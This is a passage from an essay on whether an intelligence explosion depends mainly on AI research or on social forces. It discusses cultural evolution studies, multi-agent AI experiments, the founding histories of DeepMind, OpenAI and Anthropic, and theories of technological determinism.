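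Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that the model's main result depends on everyone copying the most skilled person. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where people copy only a parent, or whatever behaviour is most common, larger groups are no more skilled than smaller ones. Henrich had shown that some learning from parents only slows the process, but his result fails if people learn only from their parents.

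The critics also doubt Henrich's definition of a complex skill as one that is hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population matters much less if complexity is defined, as the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon defined it, by how much a thing's parts depend on each other.

It may be unrealistic to assume that hunter-gatherers copy the best, but developers can easily make AI agents do so. If a program can score the agents' solutions, a developer can make every agent start from the best one so far. Larger groups may also have simpler advantages. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* notes that they contain more inventors and are less likely to lose a technology because more people know how to make it.

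### Testing whether larger groups know more

Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, tested the idea on ten island societies as they were around the time Europeans first arrived. Malekula had the fewest types of tools for fishing and other marine foraging, with 13, and Hawaii had the most, with 71. Islands with small populations had simpler tools. Islands suit this test because researchers can tell roughly how much contact each one had with others, which is harder on a continent. But ten is a small sample, and the anthropologist Dwight Read concludes in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that neither the Oceanic nor the Tasmanian data support Henrich's model.

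Larger studies also disagree. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 groups of farmers and herders, larger populations had more varied and complex tools. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food seems to predict the variety and complexity of tools better than population size does. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review that found that more than two-thirds of tests so far did not support the population hypothesis.

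Experiments make it easier to isolate the effect of group size, but their results are mixed too:

- Derex and colleagues reported in 2013 that larger groups were better at preserving a complicated technology. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that this is evidence about keeping complexity, not about increasing it.
- Muthukrishna and colleagues had people learn difficult tasks such as tying complex knots. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, people who could learn from five others did much better over successive generations than people who could learn from only one.
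- In a paper-plane experiment, participants who saw one earlier plane made planes that flew farther over the generations, but those who saw two or four did not. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* suggests that the extra examples may have overwhelmed their working memory.

*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports a computer-based experiment in which groups made more complex virtual objects than any isolated individual could in the same time. Groups did best when they were large but only partly connected, perhaps because people who all see the same thing tend to try the same thing. The participants' own reasoning also mattered for innovation.

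The evidence that groups know more than individuals is therefore much better than the evidence that bigger groups know more than smaller ones. The evidence about groups and individuals is still a problem for a theory of intelligence that covers only single minds, but it does not show that the size of a society is the main cause of its progress.

### Why chimpanzees don't build cities

The obvious reply is that culture needs a certain kind of brain. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, surrounded by human language and tools. Some learned to use household objects and some signs, but none learned language as a child does, and none added anything to human culture. The humans in the house had the same surroundings, so the difference must lie mostly in the brain.

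Levy's partial answer is that human problem-solving, apart from culture, is not much more impressive than a gorilla's, and that people differ from gorillas mainly in how readily they copy. In one experiment he describes, adults pulled in sweets using a rake with its tines facing down, and many sweets slipped through. Chimpanzees flipped the rake and got more sweets, while children tended to copy the adults' inefficient method. Faithful copying put the children at a disadvantage in this task, but it also lets children learn techniques that no child could invent.

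But a strong tendency to copy is itself a feature of the brain, and Levy accepts that intelligence is necessary for human success. The evidence from Tasmania can't show how much the brain matters, because Henrich assumed that people everywhere have the same cognitive abilities. In Waters's terms, the difference-maker may be culture among human societies but the brain between humans and chimpanzees.

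Defenders of the research-first view can say that the comparison with chimpanzees fits AI better, because engineers are changing the brain. If a fairly small biological change made human culture possible, a fairly small change in an AI system might also have enormous effects. This is a good reason not to dismiss a single technical breakthrough. But the biological change had those effects only because the people who had it lived in groups and learned from each other for thousands of generations. Engineers might be able to shorten that process, but the comparison doesn't show that they could skip it.

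### Whether it has already happened

If a society can become more intelligent, perhaps the singularity has already happened. The statistician Cosma Shalizi suggested this in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short blog post that he called a "semi-crank pet notion". He identified the singularity with the industrial revolution and said it was over by the end of 1918. He argued that technology had grown unpredictably, daily life had changed beyond recognition, people had become closely bound up with machines, and markets and modern bureaucracies served as vast, inhuman systems for processing information.

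In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell drops the end date and describes an ongoing "Slow Singularity", with AI as its latest stage. He draws on a 2025 paper in *Science* he wrote with Shalizi, Evans and the psychologist Alison Gopnik. They treat large language models as cultural and social technologies, comparable to markets and bureaucracies. A market condenses what millions of people know into prices, so a buyer can respond to a copper shortage without knowing what caused it. A language model similarly condenses a huge amount of written culture into a form people can use.

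This view explains where language models get much of their ability, and why their effects depend on how people use them. It is less useful for explaining why one laboratory gets ahead of another, since all laboratories can draw on much the same culture. It also applies less well to an agent that carries out a research task for hours than to a model that answers questions, because a market does not design experiments.

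Whether the industrial revolution was a singularity depends on the definition. It would probably not meet Vinge's, which requires superhuman intelligence. Shalizi himself wrote that his inhuman systems "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". A large company is arguably more intelligent than any of its employees, since it can design an airliner and none of them could do so alone. But companies have not used that advantage to design much better companies, which then design better ones still. Groups have long been more intelligent than any individual in this sense without causing the runaway process that Good described.

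### When a group of agents beats one

Researchers can use AI agents to test directly whether groups outperform individuals. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations. They kept the instructions, tools and compute the same, so a group couldn't win just by using more compute. The results depended heavily on the task.

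| Task | How the agents worked together | Change compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | A central agent coordinated the others | 80.8% better |
| Web browsing | Agents exchanged information directly | 9.2% better |
| Planning in a game | All four kinds of group | 39% to 70% worse |

Financial analysis splits easily into parts that agents can do at the same time. In planning, each step depends on the last, and agents that communicate through short messages lose some of what a single agent would remember. Groups also tended to do worse than single agents on tasks that a single agent got right more than 45% of the time. Agents that worked separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a central agent checked their work.

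Debate among agents looks more like the societies Evans and colleagues have in mind, but it may not outperform repeated answers from a single model. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small language models in debates between three agents over three rounds. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three sets of questions. But the advantage disappeared when the same model answered each question nine times independently and the most common answer was chosen. On one set of questions, this method scored 2.3 points higher than debate. The debates also took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as much text.

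This comparison matters for any claim about collective intelligence, because a group usually gets more attempts than an individual. Much of the apparent benefit of discussion may come simply from making nine attempts. But discussion did correct some mistakes. When most agents were wrong in the first round, teams of different models overturned the wrong majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. This fits the idea that variety helps a group more than size does.

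Variety can also make a group perform worse. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that adding a weaker model to a debate could make the group do worse than if its members had never talked. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), some debaters misled the judge with overconfident rhetoric and others echoed each other. Only collaborative debate beat the stronger single agent on average.

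Adding more agents doesn't reliably improve performance. According to *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance on reasoning tasks dropped sharply once groups grew past their best size, and groups of small models never beat one model alone. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of skills could nearly match a group's performance with much less computation, until the library held too many easily confused skills.

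These results count against the simple idea that a society of agents is smarter than one agent. They fit better with the claim by Evans and colleagues that groups need good institutions, since the central checker in the experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues is a very basic institution. But most of the tests used exam questions or other short tasks. Human teams are most useful on projects that take months and need several kinds of expertise, and none of these studies shows how groups of agents would do on such projects.

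### Who builds the society

Even if well-organized groups of agents turn out to be the way to superhuman intelligence, someone still has to decide how many agents there are, what each one does and who checks the results. A laboratory can make and test these decisions just as it tests an algorithm. According to this reply, Evans and colleagues have described a different system for researchers to build, and building it would still be the decisive step.

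The word "social" also has two meanings here: it can refer to interactions among the parts of a system, or to the movements, institutions and cultures around its builders. Proponents of the research-first view deny only that social forces of the second kind are decisive. A million agents arguing in one company's data centre could be a society in the first sense even if the public had no influence on them and did not know they existed.

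Evans and colleagues could point out that the engineers would need knowledge from outside computer science. Social scientists have spent a century studying how hierarchy, team size and disagreement affect groups, and Evans and colleagues say almost none of this work has been applied to AI reasoning. But this point would only widen the definition of research to include sociology.

Their stronger answer is that people will remain part of the system. In the mixed society they expect, companies, governments and billions of users all change how it works, as in Vinge's network route, and no laboratory designs the whole. According to Levy, this could last because groups deliberate better when their members think differently, so even very intelligent AI systems would benefit from keeping humans involved. But developers might get the same variety more cheaply by training several different AI systems.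 Human society would then matter to the explosion only while people contributed something engineers could not build into the agents.

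## What singularity-minded groups contributed

On the research-first view, social movements are at most a background condition. If any movement did more, it was probably one whose members had spent years hoping for or worrying about a singularity, because many of them knew the founders of today's leading AI companies. Journalists and a long lawsuit have also made public an unusual amount of evidence about what happened.

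The groups overlap. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, set out to design AI that would be friendly to humans, and from 2006 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The rationalist community formed around Yudkowsky's writing about how to think more clearly. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and some of them decided that AI was among the most serious dangers facing humanity.

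Groups like these can supply money, introductions, recruits, goals or technical results. Another investor can often replace the money, but a laboratory with different goals might build something else or release it at a different time.

### How DeepMind got its first money

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist, was looking for money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the brain can do. Few investors were interested in AI, but Shane Legg, one of his two DeepMind co-founders, already knew people who were. Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, describes Legg as Hassabis's link to people like Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that year.

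*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) draws on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs. It reports that Yudkowsky then introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, a technology investor who had helped to start the Summit. Hassabis had prepared for a year and planned to get Thiel's attention by talking about chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (roughly $2.25 million), and he became DeepMind's first major investor.

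Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has long worried about AI, played a smaller part, though he sometimes gets similar credit. In a correction to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, a commenter who is evidently Tallinn says his fund missed the first investment round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of DeepMind.

Thiel's money was hard to replace in 2010, but large technology companies were soon offering far more. In the autumn of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto published a neural network that recognized objects in pictures with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it, and Hinton then held an auction in which Google, Microsoft and DeepMind also took part. The three researchers stopped the bidding at $44 million because they wanted to work for Google. That was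 nearly twenty times what Thiel had put into DeepMind two years earlier. By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook were trying to buy DeepMind, and Google eventually bought it for $650 million.

Thiel had stopped investing by then. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, he thought in late 2012 that DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

If Thiel had turned Hassabis down, an ordinary investor would probably have backed a company like DeepMind by about 2013. Yudkowsky's introduction may therefore have brought DeepMind forward by up to three years, or by much less if Hassabis would soon have found another investor. It did not bring forward Hinton's result, which came from a university.

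Money from the same circle also didn't guarantee success. Vicarious, another company with similar ambitions, started in 2010, and one of its founders had worked at Thiel's venture capital firm. It raised $250 million from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others, but it never became a leader in AI, and a company owned by Google's parent bought it in 2022.

### The emails behind OpenAI

A popular story about OpenAI starts with a quarrel between Elon Musk and Larry Page, who was then Google's chief executive. Metz and colleagues report that the two argued at Musk's birthday celebration in July 2015 about whether AI would destroy humanity. Page hoped that people would merge with intelligent machines, and he called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. According to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026), Musk later testified in court that Page had once told him it would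 be fine if AI wiped out humanity so long as the AI survived. Their discussions helped to motivate the creation of OpenAI.

But the idea for the project came before the party. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces an email of 25 May 2015 to Musk from Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Altman wrote that humanity almost definitely could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

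Other sources also describe fear of Google and DeepMind. Fortune (2023) attributes OpenAI's nonprofit form to Google's purchase of DeepMind and the founders' fear of a monopoly. Tom's Hardware reports Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In February 2016, Musk told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

These statements are not neutral evidence of motive. Musk wrote that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract talented people, so its noble language was partly advertising. His testimony came from a lawsuit in which he accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission. The jury rejected his claims without ruling on their merits, so the verdict doesn't settle the matter (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Altman's first email is better evidence because he wrote it privately,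 before there was anything to advertise, though he was trying to interest a rich man in his idea.

Singularity-minded writers had helped make these fears thinkable. Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of machines smarter than people. In a 2015 blog post that NonZero Newsletter quotes, Altman also repeated an old transhumanist hope that a superintelligence could help people upload themselves and "live forever in computers".

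One exchange shows how such ideas influenced a decision at OpenAI. In January 2016 someone sent Musk a post from Slate Star Codex, a popular rationalist blog, that questioned whether AI should be open to everyone. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that if AI improved explosively, open research could help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build an unsafe system. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Sutskever also valued openness as a way to recruit people, so he may have planned to drop it later anyway. But he explained the plan using "hard takeoff", a term Yudkowsky had used in his debate with Hanson.

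In his first email, Altman made a replaceability argument much like Vinge's claim that a ban only lets somebody else get there first. If someone will build AI anyway, a new laboratory affects only who builds it and how. But by acting on this belief, Altman and Musk added another competitor, which made AI development harder to stop. When enough people compete to build AI because they think it is inevitable, their belief helps make it inevitable, just as shared forecasts helped make Moore's law come true.

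### Who joined, and why

OpenAI's founders thought that good researchers mattered most. Sutskever wrote in February 2016 that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, that top people produce powerful ideas, and that large computer clusters matter less. He was one of the two students Google had hired along with Hinton, so he had come to AI through an ordinary university.

The salaries in the emails give a rough idea of how much OpenAI's mission was worth in recruiting. OpenAI first offered each member of its founding team $175,000 a year, then raised each offer by $100,000 after Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers. The team members also got stock in Y Combinator. Greg Brockman, another founder, reported that Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. Altman thought they were all motivated by the mission,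 and some of them probably gave up a lot of money for it. But a researcher could want AI to benefit humanity without having heard of the Singularity Institute.

Anthropic has a closer link to these groups. Dario Amodei, who had ties to the effective altruist community, led OpenAI's work on the language model GPT-3. As Metz and colleagues tell it, he was unhappy that a $1 billion deal with Microsoft in 2019 was making OpenAI too commercial. He and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. In 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic to build AI under the tight controls that effective altruists favoured.

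Effective altruists and their allies also provided much of Anthropic's early money. According to the company's announcements, Tallinn led its first round of $124 million in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million round the next year. As with DeepMind, large companies followed with far more money, and by the end of 2023 Amazon and Google had agreed to invest $6 billion.

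A commenter called "Utilitarian" had described this pattern years earlier, under Carrico's *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a blog post critical of transhumanists. He compared AI to HIV research, which drew good medical researchers because activists had won plentiful funding for it. Many of the activists joined once the cause was popular, but the first few had special reasons, such as the death of someone they loved. He argued that a small group with unusual beliefs could likewise matter a great deal while a field is unpopular, but hardly at all once it is fashionable. He also thought the Singularity Institute would succeed only if it attracted so many of the world's best minds that Yudkowsky's own later work became relatively unimportant. Many such people did take up the problem, but most of them joined companies.

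### Technical results

The groups' technical contribution is harder to find. The leading AI systems are neural networks, which Hinton was promoting long before any of these groups could have influenced him. Wright (2026), a journalist, remembers interviewing Hinton for an article that appeared in the winter of 1984, nine years before Vinge's paper on the singularity and sixteen years before the Singularity Institute existed. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use, in 2017. The Singularity Institute's attempts to design a friendly AI played no comparable part in the development of these systems.

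People connected with the groups did produce important results inside the companies. Besides GPT-3, the best example is a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, who was close to the rationalists and effective altruists, with Legg, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip they preferred from each pair. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned to move in ways that this model rated highly. After fewer than a thousand comparisons, it could do a backflip. Christiano and his colleagues were worried about AI and were interested in the method because it might make AI do what people want. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, a commercial product. Other researchers had used human feedback to train machines before the 2017 paper.

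The differences between laboratories often had little to do with views about the singularity. The LessWrong *Book review* reports that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated the benefits of simply making models larger and fell behind for a while. Hassabis and his colleagues thought of themselves as scientists and looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force, while OpenAI gave its engineers more respect. Both companies wanted to build AGI, so their shared goal cannot explain why OpenAI got ahead.

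### Discoveries made more than once

These contributions would matter less if others would have made the same discoveries anyway. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked whether inventions are inevitable, and listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus (by Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (by Darwin and Wallace). They argued that talented people are always fairly common, so new inventions depend heavily on what a culture already has. For example, a steamboat requires a steam engine, and once a culture has both boats and steam engines, several people are likely to try combining them.

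The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries look like one person's work only because others gave up when they heard the news. In his view, a genius makes many discoveries that various other scientists would eventually have made, so it would take a lot of ordinary scientists to replace one genius.

The AI example is backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks. It calculates how much the strength of each connection in a network affects the network's error. Suppose that a small increase in one connection's strength raises the next unit's output by twice as much, and that an increase in that output raises the error by three times as much. The error then rises by 2 × 3 = 6 times the change in the connection, so the method weakens the connection a little. Backpropagation works backwards from the error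 and reuses its results, so it can calculate this for every connection in one pass. Testing the connections one at a time would take a million extra runs for a network with a million connections.

Several people discovered backpropagation independently. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published the core calculation in 1970, without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed it in his doctoral thesis in 1974, David Parker and Yann LeCun each described versions in 1985, and David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Even if any one of them had worked on something else, the field would almost certainly have had backpropagation by the end of the 1980s.

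But the result that set off the auction for Hinton's team came 26 years after the famous paper. It required more data, faster chips, and researchers who kept working on neural networks while most of the field did something else. The method was easy to replace, but the small group that kept using it may not have been.

Lists of multiple discoveries also can't show how long a discovery would have been delayed without one of its discoverers. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other biologists rediscovered them in 1900. That counts as a multiple discovery, but a 34-year delay could make an enormous difference in AI.

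The evidence on multiples gives the research-first view mixed support. It suggests that no particular movement or laboratory is likely to decide whether a discovery happens. But Ogburn and Thomas attributed multiples to culture, and if they are right, individual researchers' work depends on a social process that would have produced similar researchers anyway.

### What catching up can show

AI companies often catch up with each other quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about a year later Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in a popular public ranking. Google also recovered after it seemed to have lost the race to OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby says the big surprise is how effectively Google and Hassabis responded, with a Gemini model that prompted a "code red" at OpenAI. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated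 that the best open models, whose files anyone can download, lagged behind the best models overall by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of about a year.

These figures measure how long it takes to copy something after someone has demonstrated it, which could be much less than the time it would take to do it first. Each company may therefore bring progress forward by more than a few months. Rivals learn from a demonstration that the goal is possible and roughly how to reach it. They can also hire people who worked on it and show the result to their own investors.

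Suppose one company demonstrates a new kind of AI in 2022 and a rival matches it in 2023. If the rival was already working on the same idea, it might have succeeded in 2023 anyway, so the first company brought the result forward by one year. But without the demonstration, the rival might not have started until 2027 and might then have needed three years. In that case, the first company brought the result forward by eight years, from 2030 to 2022. These cases cannot be distinguished by the one-year lag alone.

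Even experts can be hard to persuade before a demonstration. In 2022, Bill Gates told Altman and Brockman that he doubted large language models could work and would stay sceptical until one passed something like an advanced biology exam. Five months later they showed him GPT-4, which answered 59 of 60 questions correctly. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, about ten years before most researchers had expected. Rivals with similar doubts might have waited a long time before spending large sums.

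A leading company can also deter potential rivals. Willison (2026) quotes an email from October 2022 in which Altman told OpenAI's board that the company's approach would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. If this worked, a company could keep its lead by deterring potential rivals, one of which would otherwise have made the same advance.

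Work that rivals had done before the demonstration would be better evidence of replaceability. Anthropic, for example, had already built a similar product by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But Anthropic's founders had worked on language models at OpenAI, so this was not an independent discovery of the kind Ogburn and Thomas had in mind.

### Effects on timing, safety and competition

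ChatGPT is also the best evidence that these groups affected the timing of events. Willison notes that OpenAI nearly didn't release it. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, the company released it hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot. If effective altruists had not helped to create Anthropic as a more careful rival, OpenAI might have waited longer. ChatGPT's success then made it much harder for anyone to be cautious. Google rushed out a chatbot called Bard, and a few months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". The groups may therefore have sped up the release of AI systems, although many of their members wanted the opposite.

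They also affected safety practice, though how much this achieved is less clear. When DeepMind's founders sold the company, they insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee its AGI. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered the founders more money but would not accept these conditions. The LessWrong *Book review*, however, says Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could provide enough computing power. He also thought Zuckerberg did not see that AI was more important than virtual reality.

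The board first met on 14 August 2015, at Musk's company SpaceX. Musk helped found OpenAI later that year, and Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed. In November, Altman proposed that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. So each new company brought safety rules, but it also increased the competition that made those rules harder to keep.

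The most obvious effect of singularity-minded groups is the competition among AI laboratories. Hassabis had hoped that one team of elite scientists would build AGI together in something like a Manhattan Project. Mallaby writes that he was never part of the singularity crowd, but he shared its assumption that a single project would be safest. Musk and Altman distrusted the people who would control such a project, so they started another, which Amodei later left for similar reasons. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis now worries about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and says that people are in "the foothills of the singularity".

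Some kind of race would have happened without these groups. Baidu, Google and Microsoft were already bidding against each other for Hinton's team in 2012, and they didn't need Yudkowsky to convince them that AI was valuable. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer isn't convinced, because much of Mallaby's own evidence suggests that Altman and Musk triggered it for personal reasons, and because hostile countries have cooperated on nuclear weapons. Both could be partly right. Large companies would have competed over AI products anyway, but they might not have started competing over AGI so early.

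These groups seem to have influenced when and how a singularity would happen, but none of this shows that they determined whether it will. Someone who holds the research-first view could call those effects secondary. But the effects could still be important, because the number of competitors and how careful they are could determine who controls the first superhuman AI.

### Credit from friends and enemies

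Altman made the strongest statement of the groups' importance when he wrote on Twitter on 3 February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI (post reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023).

Altman is right about DeepMind's funding. His claim about OpenAI is harder to check. In his 2015 emails to Musk, he wrote about Google and not about Yudkowsky, whose influence may have come through conversations or Bostrom's book. The claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else seems wrong, since Hinton's team did far more to convince the large companies. Altman also had a reason to exaggerate, because Yudkowsky had been accusing people like him of putting everyone in danger. Smoking Robot describes the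 post as Altman firing back.

Critics can also exaggerate these groups' influence. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reviews Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, an attack on Silicon Valley's ideas about the future that opens with Yudkowsky. An unusual thinker with grand ambitions is a more engaging subject to open with than a cloud computing contract. In 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' claims about a technology's power and objects only to the consequences. Critics can do the same with a movement by believing its members' claims to have changed history and then blaming them for it.

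Carrico avoided this mistake in 2007 but made another. He thought the singularity movement was a "Robot Cult" whose leading figures were no more than ordinarily intelligent, and he put the chance of the scenarios they discussed close to zero, so he didn't expect some of their readers and friends to soon help start important companies. But he and "Utilitarian" agreed that transhumanists underestimated how much ordinary corporations, universities and governments would do, and they were largely right. Google and Microsoft paid for much of the later work, and universities trained Hinton's students.

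The available evidence is also biased towards the groups. Rationalists and effective altruists argue in public and at great length, so historians can trace an idea from a blog post to an email. There is much less public evidence of why Google was willing to pay $44 million for three researchers in 2012, although that decision may have mattered more than most of the blog posts.

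## Whether societies can slow or redirect the research

Singularity-minded groups seem to have changed when and how AI companies worked, but none of them could forbid the work, as a government can. If collective decisions can stop an intelligence explosion, delay it for decades or make developers build something different, then society helps determine the outcome. Vinge thought governments would fail, because a country that refrained would only let someone else get there first. Historians and social scientists have long argued about whether anyone could have slowed or stopped the development of older machines.

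### Why the steam-mill came after the hand-mill

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. Karl Marx famously expressed it in 1847, when he wrote that the hand-mill brings a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, divided this view into two claims, that technologies arrive in a fixed order and that each one forces a certain kind of society on its users.

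Heilbroner thought the claim that technologies develop in a fixed order was roughly right. In his view, people could not reach the age of the steam-mill before going through the age of the hand-mill, or get nuclear power before mastering electricity. He gave three pieces of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, as Merton had found. Technology rarely leaps ahead, since nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. And many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do in 25 or even 50 years, which would make little sense if inventions arrived at random. Heilbroner said this evidence made the idea plausible but did not prove it.

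His explanation is more convincing than his evidence. People can build only what they understand and have the skill to make. Hero of Alexandria made a steam engine in ancient times, but it was an expensive toy. A useful engine needs large, accurately cast iron cylinders, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Other industries must also be able to supply the parts, which takes specialized firms and capital that builds up slowly.

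But societies can move through Heilbroner's fixed order of technological stages at different speeds. He accepted that some societies had kept Stone Age tools into modern times, and that classical China developed great technical skill in some fields while neglecting production. A society could therefore stay for centuries at the stage just before superhuman AI without contradicting his claim that the order is fixed.

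Heilbroner was more cautious about the claim that machines determine the kind of society. A hand-mill needs skilled craftsmen, who can work at home and choose their hours. A steam-mill needs less-skilled workers, who come to the factory when the machinery starts, and managers to supervise them. But the Soviet Union had much the same machines as the capitalist countries, so Heilbroner thought Marx should have said that the steam-mill brings the industrial manager. He could not tell whether computers would bring capitalists or commissars, but he was sure they would bring "the technician and the bureaucrat".

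Society also affects whether a technology becomes established. French and then English manufacturers tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method did not become established in either country because there was little government interest or market encouragement. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Heilbroner settled on "soft determinism", to use the philosopher William James's term, in which technology strongly influences society but does not act alone.

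He also thought determinism was a problem of a particular period, in which markets and science had set off rapid technical change while the means of controlling it were "still rudimentary". If he was right, technology looks unstoppable partly because nobody has built the institutions that could stop it. This challenges the research-first view, because its claim that society can't interfere would then depend on how weak society's controls are.

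### How competition takes the choice away

A determinist still has to explain why societies don't refuse a technology they dislike. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he summed it up by saying that technology "merely opens the door" and military and economic competition "forces us through".

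The mechanism starts with a new technology that everyone is free to ignore. One group gains an advantage over the others by using it. The rest then have to adopt it too or gradually lose resources to that group. In the end, nearly everyone who still has any power has adopted the technology, even if most people would have preferred that nobody did.

Suppose ten countries have economies of the same size. Nine refuse a technology and grow at 2% a year, while the tenth adopts it and grows at 10%. After 30 years, the tenth country's economy is larger than the other nine combined, so most of the world economy uses the technology even though the nine still refuse it. If the technology had raised growth only to 3%, the adopter would have about 13% of the world economy after 30 years, and the others could probably accept that.

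Military competition can work much faster. The interview summary *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* uses the example of Japan, which had deliberately limited its technological development. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry sailed into Tokyo Bay with steam-powered warships, and the United States forced Japan to open itself to trade. Within 15 years Japan had a new government that was desperate to catch up. But Japan's policy of restraint had lasted for centuries before it failed, and it failed when a stronger rival arrived from outside.

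Dafoe also denies that history is just the sum of what people try to achieve. A change can set off reactions that cancel it out, as when the German and Japanese economies returned to their earlier growth paths within a decade of the Second World War. Similarly, if one AI company stopped work, its customers and some of its researchers could go to a rival, which would then grow faster.

He thinks AI breakthroughs are hard to prevent once computing is cheap, because any PhD student can then experiment, and somebody is likely to find the idea even if earlier researchers missed it. Backpropagation, for example, didn't have much effect until computing became cheap. Each breakthrough therefore has a period in which it will probably happen, and the price of computing matters more than any one researcher. A government that could keep large amounts of computing scarce might be able to delay a breakthrough.

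This mechanism is the best support for the view that political choice can't stop a singularity, because it explains why societies with very different values would all adopt a breakthrough that gave them enough power. But it requires independent rivals, an advantage large enough to threaten those who refuse it, and no dependable way for the rivals to agree to hold back together. These conditions can change. If rivals could check on each other, for example, a country could refuse the technology without losing out to one that secretly used it.

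Dafoe directs work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and the argument that nobody can stop AI development is obviously useful to a company that wants to continue it. When critics complain that talk of inevitable AGI deprives citizens of agency, he replies that people who want to shape history shouldn't start with a "naive model of what's possible", because they would waste their effort where it achieves least. He thinks people can still influence who develops a technology, how they develop it and what they use it for first. His reply seems fair, provided that he is right about where effort achieves least.

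### What the bicycle shows about design

Many sociologists and historians of technology reject determinism altogether. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker proposed studying the social construction of technology, or how different groups decide what a machine is for and which version works best. Their best-known example is the bicycle.

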